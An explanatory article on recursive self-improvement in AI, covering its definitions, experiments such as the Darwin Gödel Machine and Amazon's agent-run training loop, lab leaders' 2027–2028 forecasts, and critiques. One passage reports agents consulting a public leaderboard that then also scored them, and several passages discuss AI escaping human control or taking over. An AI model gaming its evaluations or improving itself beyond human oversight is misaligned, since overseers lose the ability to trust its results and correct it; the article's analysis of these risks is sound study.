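# Recursive self-improvement in AI: its meaning, the forecasts of lab leaders, and the evidence on whether it is near

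## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve their successors, and each successor is better at improving the next. The idea seemed futuristic for decades. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it now seems plausible, because current AI systems can program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently over long periods. AI companies have started to pursue it.

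Authors differ on how much human work the process can include and still count as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Favaro and Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), reserve the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and they add that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has not yet built such a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also counts a process in which AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure produce each round of improvement together, provided that the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. Two people who agree on what a laboratory is doing can therefore disagree on whether RSI has begun there.

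### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

The idea goes back to Irving John Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his 1965 argument. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

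Every step of Good's argument except the last follows more or less from the definition. The last step also requires the machines' ability to grow faster than the difficulty of improving them, a premise Good did not state. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop hits a bottleneck, and whether these effects are strong enough to prevent one in AI is an empirical question. Good also started from a machine that already beats every human at everything, whereas today's debate is about systems that program very well but do other things unevenly.

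Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. Cunningham and colleagues trace it to his texts of 2001 and 2008 but call its origin unclear. He applied it to "seed AI", his name for a system that starts the process by improving its own design. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky's definition depended on whether a change expands the system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance at some task. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes such a system more briefly as one that "gets better at getting better". A chess program that becomes a stronger player by playing against itself does not meet this definition, because it gets no better at designing chess programs.

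### From idea to finished model

Work on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, starts with an idea for getting a better result, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the network or the way it learns. Researchers turn the idea into code and test it, usually on small models or in short runs, because a full run is too expensive to use on untested ideas. Ideas that work go into the main training run, where the model first learns from an enormous body of text (pre-training) and then from selected examples and scored attempts at tasks (post-training). Researchers then test the model and use the results to help decide what to try next.

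AI already takes part in most of this. The code stage has changed fastest. Anthropic says its staff wrote code by hand in 2021–2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents (AI systems that work in a loop with tools such as a text editor) to write and edit whole files. At the experiment stage, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) lists agents that do machine-learning engineering, search for new algorithms and tune GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on chips. Some agents run a whole research workflow, from generating an idea to writing the paper.

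People still choose what AI should improve and check the results. In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, says that humans decide which part of the code AI should improve and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Schlak also reports that Anthropic's developers have AI write more than 80% of their code but must check it line by line.

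All the stages use computing power, or "compute", which can be divided into three kinds. Training compute is used for the final training run, experimental compute for testing research ideas, and inference compute for running finished models, either for customers or as research assistants inside the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. Even a company with an unlimited supply of clever AI researchers would still need chips to run their experiments.

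AI research produces new abilities and also improves algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the same result takes a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms are the part of AI progress that researchers, human or artificial, can produce without anyone buying more hardware.

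### Measuring the speed-up

Uplift and acceleration are often confused. Uplift is how much faster or more productive a person or team is with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities are improving than in an earlier period. Uplift does not produce an equal amount of acceleration. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half running and reading experiments, and AI makes the coding three times as fast. Her week's work now takes two-thirds of a week, so her uplift is 1.5 rather than 3. If the company's chips were already fully booked, she spends some of the time she saves waiting for them, and the models may improve hardly any faster than before.

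Measuring acceleration also requires a measure of capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one called ECI, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. Points on an index have no natural unit, so a model at 150 is not 7% more capable than a model at 140. The useful comparison is how many points are gained per year in different periods. Cunningham and colleagues rely on such measures but warn that both the time horizon and the ECI have flaws.

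### Four claims under one name

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term RSI in most of their analysis because writers use it inconsistently. They define several narrower terms instead. With full automation added in Favaro and Clark's sense, the claims that travel under the name are these:

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI contributes to its own improvement | The outputs of AI systems today return as inputs to AI development tomorrow (a feedback loop) |
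| Full automation of AI R&D | AI designs and develops its successor with no human research work |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or compute |
| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

Cunningham and colleagues use "automatability" instead of full automation. They define it as the point at which AI can make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might reach that point and still employ people, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

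AI can contribute to its own development without automating it. For example, AI can write most of a laboratory's code while people choose every research question and judge every result. Similarly, engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, but this does not mean that chips design themselves. Cunningham and colleagues note that a definition of recursive self-improvement that requires only a contribution would cover almost any technology in history.

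Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. If a laboratory replaced all its researchers with AI systems of the same quality and cost, its pace of progress would not change on the day of the switch. Afterwards, better models would do better research, but the remaining ideas would be harder to find. Economists express the balance between these two effects as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input with the others held fixed. Here the output is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the input is the level of efficiency already reached, including the help from the better models that this level makes possible.

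If the elasticity is 0.5, doubling efficiency raises the yearly gain by about 41%. Because that gain is added to a base twice as large, the growth rate falls by 29%, for example from 100% a year to 71%. Growth therefore slows even though the laboratory has no human researchers left. At an elasticity of exactly one, the growth rate stays constant. Self-sustaining acceleration means that each advance raises the growth rate, which happens only when the elasticity is above one.

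If the elasticity is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before: a year, six months, three months and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and if capabilities keep pace with efficiency, the result is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense. (Many writers use the phrase more loosely, for any very rapid, runaway rise.) But this happens only if the elasticity stays above one. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each of which uses half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the compute for that process to almost nothing, training still needs at least half the original compute, so efficiency roughly doubles and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", and they consider spurts likely because AI helps with some parts of model training much more than with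 others.

The four claims also don't necessarily come true in a fixed order. For example, progress could accelerate while people still do part of the research, if AI made them productive enough. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't necessarily support another.

### Loops that have already run

Limited versions of the process exist. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. It sorts them by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, the evaluator that judges it, or AI research itself) and by who validates the change. Its main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, and open-ended RSI, in which the system also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanism that produces it. Nearly all the papers describe the bounded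 kind, usually with automatic scoring of each change and a human audit of the outcome. The survey covers only published work, so it may miss the most advanced research.

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, a language model proposes edits to a program, an automatic scorer runs each version, and the better versions become the starting point for further edits. The language model and the scorer don't change. AlphaEvolve found a faster method of matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks. On a set of open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Another of its discoveries freed about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. That is a large saving at Google's size, but it is a one-off gain and does little to make AlphaEvolve better at finding further improvements.

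The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to an AI that works on itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced them with tests. The system began with one simple coding agent. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from a growing archive studied the logs of its own failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent then took a programming test and joined the archive if it still worked. Over the run, scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing code repositories, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages.

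The changes were to the harness, the code around the language model that gives it tools and a way of working. The language model and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and it did worse. This comparison matters more for recursion than the headline scores because it suggests that improved agents were better at making further improvements. However, *Dalek* (2026) cites a finding that, with equal budgets, automatic changes to a harness do not consistently beat letting the model use more compute on each problem. It also describes an earlier experiment, STOP, in which a program for improving programs received itself as input. Average performance rose with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

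In June 2026, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon reported a loop in which AI agents train a model. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), the agents post-trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to enter a public competition on reasoning puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked in parallel, changing the training data and recipe, launching the runs and evaluating the results. Another agent then rewrote the search policy for the next round. The starting model, the evaluation code and the governing rules, which the group called a "constitution", stayed fixed. The score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, which ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry scored 0.87.

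Shi and colleagues put more weight on a policy change the system made partway through. In the third round, the agents raised their internal test score to a record 0.93, but the competition score barely moved. The system then began looking for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the competition score. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls an update "meta-level" if it changes the mechanism of improvement itself and later rounds keep the change. The new policy meets that standard in a small way. But the human-written constitution had already ranked the competition score above the internal one and named the gap between them as a warning signal, so the system had a strong hint. The new policy raised the competition score only from 0.85 to 0.86, in a single campaign without replication. The system also consulted the public leaderboard between rounds, so the final score is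 partly a result on a test it had used to guide its changes. The model being trained was never used as one of the research agents, and each round started again from the same base, so a better model did not make the next round's agents more capable.

### Levels of autonomy and the question of the "self"

Duan, Liu and colleagues proposed a scale for such systems, from Level 1 to Level 5, in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint of September 2026. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, AI systems become better at identifying their own weaknesses and deciding how to address them, and eventually they make "meta-improvements", improving the way they improve. Duan, Liu and colleagues concede that the effort is pointless if building and testing each successor costs more than the successor is worth. The scale ranks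 systems by how much judgement people have handed over, not by speed of progress, so a Level 5 system could still improve slowly. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that because the handover is gradual, there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

In the same article, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, rejected the whole prospect as "nonsense". He said that computer systems that refine themselves in response to feedback have existed for decades, and that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the result thoroughly in the real world. Salvaggio makes a related point by asking what exactly the "self" is. The "self" that improves between one version of Claude and the next is a company, including its staff, chips, data and tests as well as its model.

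Some proponents accept this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "self" is meant structurally, only to say that the process feeds back into itself. But a loop that runs through a whole company may owe its progress to hiring and new data centres, so anyone who calls it recursive has to say which parts still depend on people and purchases. The objection is strong against the idea of a lone program that rewrites itself into something greater. It is weaker against self-sustaining acceleration, because that definition already treats staff and chips as outside inputs and holds them constant. A company whose models improved faster and faster with the same people and hardware would meet it, wherever one drew the boundary of the self.

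## Why lab leaders expect it within a few years

In 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said that AI was already helping to build its successors, and a few gave dates for when it could do so without people. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that AI companies define RSI differently, so the leaders don't all have the same event in mind.

### Forecasts still open

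Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made the most precise forecast. In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) gave a probability of at least 60% that an AI system able to "plausibly autonomously build its own successor" will exist by the end of 2028. He gave 30% for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. The forecast is about capability, so it could come true even if no company let a system do the job. The word "plausibly" will make it hard to score. Clark did not expect the event in 2026, but he thought that within a year or two a model might train its successor from start to finish at a smaller scale, where training is cheaper.

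In a June conversation for Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, Clark still named 2028 when pressed. By October, NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quoted him as thinking it "more likely we'll see full RSI" become possible in 2027. The change may be small, because his figures in May implied about 30% for the period up to the end of 2027 and at least another 30% for 2028 alone. His new statement could mean that he now thinks 2027 slightly more likely than 2028, or that he considers RSI by the end of 2027 more likely than not. The quoted passage gives no percentage that would settle which.

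OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Monday AI Radar 23*, an April 2026 newsletter, reports that OpenAI "expects" this, but a target is not necessarily a forecast, since a company can sensibly aim for a date it has only an even chance of meeting. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached an earlier milestone, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks. The same month, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cited "tentative extrapolations" that put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028. The paper's 22 authors include Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

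Anthropic as a company has been less definite. Fortune notes that it has not said how close it is to fully autonomous model improvement. *Monday AI Radar 23* nevertheless describes the company as "on track" to fully automate AI R&D as soon as early 2027. In the November Substack essay *2027*, The Random Archivist attributes a weaker claim to Anthropic's safety planning, that it is plausible systems could by then "fully automate or dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Dramatic acceleration could happen while people still ran the research. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* forecasts that, if the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

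Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "is starting to happen across the industry". He must have meant a process that still involves people, since Anthropic had written three months earlier that it had no fully autonomous system of this kind. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) summarises his warning that, without sufficient safeguards, RSI could eventually outrun humanity's ability to understand and control AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined the call for a slower pace. TimesLIVE also reports that some unnamed AI executives put RSI three to five years away, later than Clark's date.

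Altman had used similar language in June 2025, when he called AI researchers' use of AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", according to IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'*. He reasoned that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, progress will speed up even though no system is rewriting itself unaided.

Google's leaders spoke later and made weaker claims, without predicting that researchers would become unnecessary. According to The Random Archivist, co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models creating the next models together. On 28 October, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already improving Google's training and release speed, and that he expected RSI to speed things up further over the next twelve months.

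| Speaker | Date | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement | End of 2027 | About 30% |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | The same | End of 2028 | 60% or more |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October 2026 | "Full RSI" becomes possible | 2027, now likelier than 2028 | No figure |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, no figure |
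| Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI, with Clark and 20 others | September 2026 | AI automates research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | "Tentative" |
| Anthropic | By April 2026 | AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | As soon as early 2027 | "Plausible" |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | AI does tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | Conditional on the trend |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | RSI in a broad sense | Already starting | No figure |
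| Sam Altman, OpenAI, and Elon Musk, xAI | September 2026 | AI improves on its own and escapes human control | "Soon", in TimesLIVE's summary | No figure |
| Sergey Brin, Google | October 2026 | Models and researchers build the next models together | Already starting | No figure |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | October 2026 | RSI speeds up Google's AI development further | October 2027 | No figure |

Only Clark's May forecast combines an event, a deadline and a probability. Much of the companies' apparent agreement comes from statements about work that people and AI already do together.

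By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2026 that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. He had little reason to play down their progress, since Meta wants capable agents as much as its rivals do. But his remark may reflect Meta's own agents more than the best ones elsewhere.

### The extrapolation argument

Clark's essay is the fullest public account of why someone inside a lab expects full automation so soon, and it relies mainly on public information. Clark argues that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, that AI research consists largely of such tasks, and that AI already does much of the engineering. If these trends continue, he expects the part of the research that still needs people to shrink to nothing.

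Clark tracks the growth in task length using METR's 50% time horizon, which by his figures rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

Clark judges that much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments. He says the field advances mostly by taking a system that works, making it bigger, seeing what breaks, finding an engineering fix and making it bigger again. New ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. Clark knows the field well and his account is credible, but he has no data on how researchers divide their time. A project also needs someone to decide which tasks are worth doing and notice when the plan is wrong.

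For AI's share of the engineering, there is evidence from the companies' own code and from benchmarks. Clark cites these among others:

- On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks was about 21.5% in September 2024. In December 2025 a model reached 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved.
- On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the top score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.
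- Anthropic asks its models to make the training code for a small language model run faster. The average speed-up went from 2.9-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up.
- On PostTrainBench, agents fine-tune small models to do better on a given test. The best agents scored 25–28% in spring 2026, against 51% for the versions that the models' human developers had made.

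Of these tests, PostTrainBench is the closest to building a successor, and AI was still far behind people on it. The gap may have narrowed since then. In RSI Arena, a similar test from October 2026, the best agent's model closed a median of 76% of the distance to a reference model, according to The Random Archivist. Clark concedes that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. Looking at the trend helps when a flaw affects only one test, but it helps less when the tests share a flaw. One possible shared flaw is that all four tests score the result automatically.

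The last step, from engineering to all of research, is an extrapolation. Clark thinks it could happen in two ways. AI might become creative enough to replace researchers at finding new directions, or it might stay uncreative and still improve itself, more slowly, because so much of the work is "schlep", his word for the tedious labour of improving and debugging. In May he thought the evidence for creativity was thin. Mathematicians had tried a Google model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and obtained 13 solutions, of which they considered one mathematically interesting. Clark also noted that, ten years after AlphaGo's "Move 37" in Go, no more impressive example of machine insight had replaced it as the standard one, and he counted this as evidence against a short timeline. He concluded that AI could automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it was not yet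 clear how much of AI research it could automate.

Clark also cited the money being invested. Automating AI R&D is the declared aim of OpenAI and several start-ups, one of which, Recursive Superintelligence, had just raised $500 million for it. He expects at least some progress when so much capital goes into one goal. This is a fair reason to expect progress, but it is little help in predicting when it will come.

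### What changed Clark's mind in October

Clark moved his forecast to 2027 because of new mathematical results that looked creative to him and because of TasteVal, a benchmark from P-Zero Research. TasteVal is meant to measure "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments to run and what the results mean. According to Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026), each model received eight problems from AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile instructions. The model proposed experiments, interpreted the results and then proposed more. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. The researchers compared 20 models with the best attempts of 24 specialists who had worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia.

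Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the human reference with less than half the experimental compute. NDTV adds that an attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as with the experts. From December 2025, the models' efficiency in using compute doubled about every three months (estimated range 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

The test addresses the weakest part of Clark's argument in May, because "schlep" excludes work such as choosing experiments. But on a second measure, the quality of the final result at a fixed budget, the doubling time was 14.6 months and there was no comparable acceleration. Reaching the same answers at lower cost would matter a great deal to a laboratory that is short of chips, but it wouldn't show that AI finds answers people would have missed. The models also received ready-made problems, and none had to train a new AI system or decide how to change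 itself. P-Zero's researchers acknowledge that they chose tasks with quick, easily checked results and that their specialists may not represent the most experienced researchers. TasteVal therefore supports a shorter forecast for AI running a research project but provides little evidence about AI choosing one.

### How a trend becomes a date

Chan and colleagues base their mid-2028 date on the length of task that AI can complete, which doubled roughly every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster rate continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months, and many AI research projects take no longer than that.

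The forecast could still be right if the horizon grew moderately slower than the fast rate, but not if growth returned to the older rate of one doubling every seven months. Clark's figure of 12 hours is for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and three months of full-time work is about 520 hours. To get from 12 to 520 hours by mid-2028, the horizon has to double between five and six times in 28 months, or about once every five months. At the older rate, it would reach only about 190 hours, less than five working weeks.

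It depends more on what a long horizon means. An AI with a 50% horizon of three months fails at half of its three-month projects, and someone has to find out which ones failed before the company builds on the results. The tasks used to measure horizons are also much shorter than three months, so the extrapolation extends the trend to lengths at which nobody has tested it.

### The September 2026 paper

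The paper by Chan and colleagues carries weight because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, as well as the philosopher Hilary Greaves. It is not an independent check on the companies, because its authors also include Pachocki, Clark, the economist Anton Korinek, who lists Anthropic as one of his affiliations, and Eric Horvitz, who works at Microsoft. Still, it shows that a short timeline has support well beyond the companies, among people who could easily have declined to sign.

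Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over most of AI R&D in the next few years, and possibly all of it. They give several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. The research is almost entirely digital and has many clear measures of success. The first company to automate it would gain a large advantage, and AI companies understand their own work and hold the data on it.

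Chan and colleagues are mainly concerned with what happens once AI systems reach expert level, so they estimate how many AI researchers a company could then run. OpenAI has enough inference compute to produce about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that all the inference compute goes to research, with none left for customers. A tenth of the lowest figure would still be 200,000 researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands.

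This workforce would keep speeding up progress if a number that Chan and colleagues call *r* is above one, the same threshold as for the elasticity. They take estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 from a study of three subfields of AI. With the average values from that study, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

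Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation sets aside limits on compute and data, and that the values behind it are uncertain. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* extends well below one, where progress would fade instead. They also name frictions that could slow or stop the process: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as training runs that last three months or more. They say nobody has the data to tell which tasks will resist automation. They note that GPT-6, OpenAI's flagship model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

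The paper's conclusion is therefore more modest than Clark's. The paper recommends that governments prepare because an intelligence explosion is possible and the stakes are high. Someone who gave full automation by 2028 only a 10% chance could accept this recommendation.

### The AI Futures Project

The forecasters with the earliest published dates work outside the AI companies. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and AI research in 2027. The group's best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. This means, roughly, that a company would rather have the AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers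 and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian, said Kokotajlo and his co-authors had pushed their forecasts back to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and to 2034 for superintelligence. By August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's median forecast was about 2030 until November, when he moved it to 2027.

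Most of the November change came from one report. METR had studied AI research inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a pace 1.7 times the historical one because of AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of that size by November. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

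| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much R&D its AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained per point of Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
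| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that match the speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent. Several use Anthropic's data, and several start from the same METR estimate. That estimate is so uncertain that METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure was 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the gain, AI's contribution was a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which is much less surprising.

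The February 2027 result deserves the least weight. Few of the model's runs reached 1.7 by November, so the filter leaves a small and unusual group. In most of these runs, AI already had the research taste of an average human researcher by September 2026. If something else explains Anthropic's speed-up, the filter has kept the wrong runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also said they had published quickly and might have made errors.

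In August, the group anchored its model by three methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the one based on uplift, which required the fewest additions because the model already predicted uplift. The model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into total coding labour. Forecasters set it using today's uplift, the capability level at which coding counts as automated, and an assumption about how much coding tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are similarly difficult, AI takes over nearly all of them at about the same time. If a few are far harder than the rest, people remain necessary long after AI does most of the work. Today's uplift can be the same in both cases, so even measuring it perfectly would not determine when coding will be automated.

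Others reacted to METR's report in a similar way, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their responses in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes in a separate post on the report, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The share of R&D that Claude leads had risen from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. Because the data cover such a short period, the projection depends heavily on the curve chosen, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate.

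Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting and treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. He also points out that small errors in a growth rate turn into large errors in the date. Over 2026, for example, the group's own forecasts moved later, into the 2030s, and then earlier, to 2027.

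### The question of incentives

The lab leaders who expect RSI soon stand to profit if people believe them, because they help run companies that sell AI. Anthropic's 2026 share offering is the clearest example. If investors believe that its product will soon do the work of AI researchers, they will value the company far more highly than one with a good coding tool. Pichai made his remark about RSI to investors on an earnings call. When Altman declared in 2025 that "the takeoff has started", some critics accused him of shameless hype, IBTimes UK reported.

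The leaders' calls for a slower pace, often cited in their defense, are only limited evidence that they are sincere. In September, Amodei, Altman and Musk, who are fierce competitors, jointly warned that the technology could slip beyond human control. Companies do not normally ask for limits on their own products. But a company that warns its product may become uncontrollable is also advertising the product's power, and a limit on everyone's pace favors the companies already ahead. A company can also call for a slowdown without slowing down itself. OpenAI's training pauses in August and September are better evidence of sincerity, though they followed security incidents and not a forecast about RSI.

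Warnings are harder to dismiss when they come from people who gave something up. Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic in September over safety concerns and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, TimesLIVE reports. His departure shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right. People who believe that transformative AI is near are also more likely to join an AI company, so its staff would tend to expect it soon even if none of them cared about money.

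Anthropic has also published caveats that work against its interest. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that the company warned that its figures on how much more code its engineers produce probably overstate the true gain. Readers can also check most of Clark's benchmark evidence without trusting his motives.

The more serious problem is limited access to data. The AI Futures Project, Todd and Mowshowitz do not depend on Anthropic's share price rising, but their November forecasts rely on what Anthropic disclosed. METR received unusually deep access, including internal benchmark scores and about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR can vouch for its conclusions because it has seen that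 evidence, but outside forecasters have to take them on trust. Their agreement with the company is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

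## Why others expect slower progress, or none

Few critics deny that AI already helps to build AI. Many expect the gains to stay gradual, because some parts of research don't speed up and new ideas get harder to find. Others doubt that today's systems can ever take over the research, or think the idea of a machine raising its own intelligence is confused. Most of what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own work is consistent with gradual gains, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that language models are a dead end.

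### Gradual gains

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, made the gradualist case in September 2026 in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He expects AI to keep improving very fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway improvement.

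Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, it works with increasing autonomy but still faces diminishing returns. Type 5 is the runaway loop. He sees real progress on the first two types because AI helps researchers and engineers at AI companies, and powerful models can train smaller ones. He has seen no clear evidence of Type 3, apart from some strong claims by Alibaba, and certainly none of Type 4.

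Naam does expect autonomous self-improvement at some point. If a system could build its own successor by 2028, as Clark forecasts, that would be sooner than Naam's evidence suggests. But it would not contradict his main claim, which is that even full autonomy would not produce a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

One of his reasons is that OpenAI's models need human help on much shorter research tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the models fell further behind the popular forecasts between June and October.

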